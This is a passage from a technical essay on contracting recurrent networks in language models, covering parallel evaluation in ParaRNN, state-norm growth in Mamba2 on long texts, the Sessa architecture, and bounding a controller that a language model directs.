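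In experiments on random recurrent networks, the number of rounds the parallel method needed rose sharply where the networks became chaotic. On a GPU, the method was about ten times faster than step-by-step computation for a predictable network and about ten times slower for an unpredictable one. Gonzalez and colleagues also simulated nine chaotic systems for 30,000 steps, along with a stable observer for each. The method needed 30,000 rounds for the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model, and three for its observer.

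Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues applied the method to language in *ParaRNN* (2025). They trained modified GRUs and LSTMs with about 7 billion parameters, and three rounds were enough in every case. The parallel version ran up to 665 times faster than a simple sequential one. Perplexity was 9.16 for the LSTM and 9.19 for the GRU, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2. Nonlinear recurrence is therefore practical at this scale, though it did not beat the linear recurrence of Mamba2.

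Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the fast convergence to contraction, because ParaRNN limits the size of its weights. But such a limit guarantees contraction only if it is low enough. For example, a GRU unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and its gates fully open computes tanh(2x), a latch that can hold either of two states and so is not contracting. A network that solved parity at every length could not be contracting either. In a separate test with one layer, the modified GRU and LSTM scored 100% on parity, while Mamba2 scored 51%.

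Fast parallel evaluation is compatible with lasting memory because it doesn't require contraction everywhere. Gonzalez and colleagues tested a particle that moves between two valleys. Nearby paths separate on the ridge but converge in each valley, where the particle spends most of its time, and the number of rounds still grew more slowly than the length of the sequence. A latch likewise has two stable states separated by an unstable boundary. Parallel evaluation is therefore a reason to use systems that contract along their typical trajectories, but it doesn't require a global guarantee.

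A global guarantee ensures that the system stays predictable throughout training, whatever the weights. RENs and R2DNs could benefit from parallel evaluation, since they otherwise run step by step, but the size of their Jacobians is an obstacle. ParaRNN's GRU keeps its state variables separate within the recurrence, so merging two steps takes one multiplication per variable. A REN with 75 states has a dense Jacobian, so merging two steps takes about 420,000 multiplications.

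### Bounded states and longer texts

Stable recurrence does not seem to be enough for a model to read texts of any length. Mamba performs worse on texts much longer than those it was trained on. In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a Mamba2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. All the eigenvalues they plotted lie between 0 and 1, yet the largest state norm grew with the length of the text.

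| tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mathematical texts (ProofPile) | 131 | 175 | 893 | 1,331 | 1,142 | 1,158 |
| books (PG19) | 159 | 161 | 166 | 876 | 1,241 | 1,243 |

The norms level off, as they should in a stable system with bounded inputs, although Lu and colleagues interpret their growth as a divergence. The model seems to fail because the norms level off too late. For example, if h(t+1) = 0.9999 h(t) + 1 and the state starts at zero, it can never exceed 10,000, but it is only 1,852 after 2,048 steps and reaches 8,057 after 16,384. If training stops at 2,048 tokens, the layers above have not been trained on states of that size, so the model fails even though the stability guarantee holds.

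Lu and colleagues compress the largest eigenvalues of a trained model and raise the smallest. They report better results on long texts, including cases where adjusting the timescale fails. Faster contraction makes the state settle sooner but shortens the model's memory.

Mamba can avoid this trade-off by keeping its timescale near zero while it must retain information. Horbatko (2026) points out in *Sessa* that this works only if the model can distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. If the two look alike, the model may preserve the wrong content.

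Sessa drops the fixed-size state instead. Each output is the sum of a new signal and a fraction γ of a weighted average of all earlier outputs. If γ is always 0.5 and the weights are equal, outputs never exceed twice the largest signal, yet the influence of the first signal fades only like 0.56/√t. After 10,000 steps it is still 0.0056, whereas a contraction rate of 0.99 would leave about 10⁻⁴⁴. The model can therefore be stable and still forget slowly, but it has to store the whole history and compute attention over it.

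### A contracting part inside a larger system

A language model could use a contracting recurrence for some of its computation and rely on attention or the text it writes for exact memory. For example, a model computing the parity of a sequence could write down the running parity after each symbol. It would then only have to combine the latest symbol with the last parity it wrote. A contracting network can do this because the written token supplies the stored bit again at full strength at every step. This method requires one extra token per symbol.

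This arrangement removes the main objection based on state tracking, but it also removes most of the guarantee. The effect of earlier inputs on the recurrent state still fades, but the complete system retains information through the text it writes, so a wrong answer in that text can affect everything that follows. Proving that the recurrent part contracts would therefore establish little about the whole model's behaviour.

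The approach is more promising when the contracting part has a narrow task and a limited set of inputs. Suppose a language model chooses targets for a machine, and a separate controller carries them out. If the controller and machine together contract for every sequence of targets, their state stays within the invariant ball described earlier for all permitted targets, however the language model chooses them. If the language model uses the machine's sensor readings to choose targets, two runs are no longer guaranteed to converge, but the bound still holds. The language model can still choose a harmful target within the permitted range, so the designer has to set that range with the worst choice in mind.
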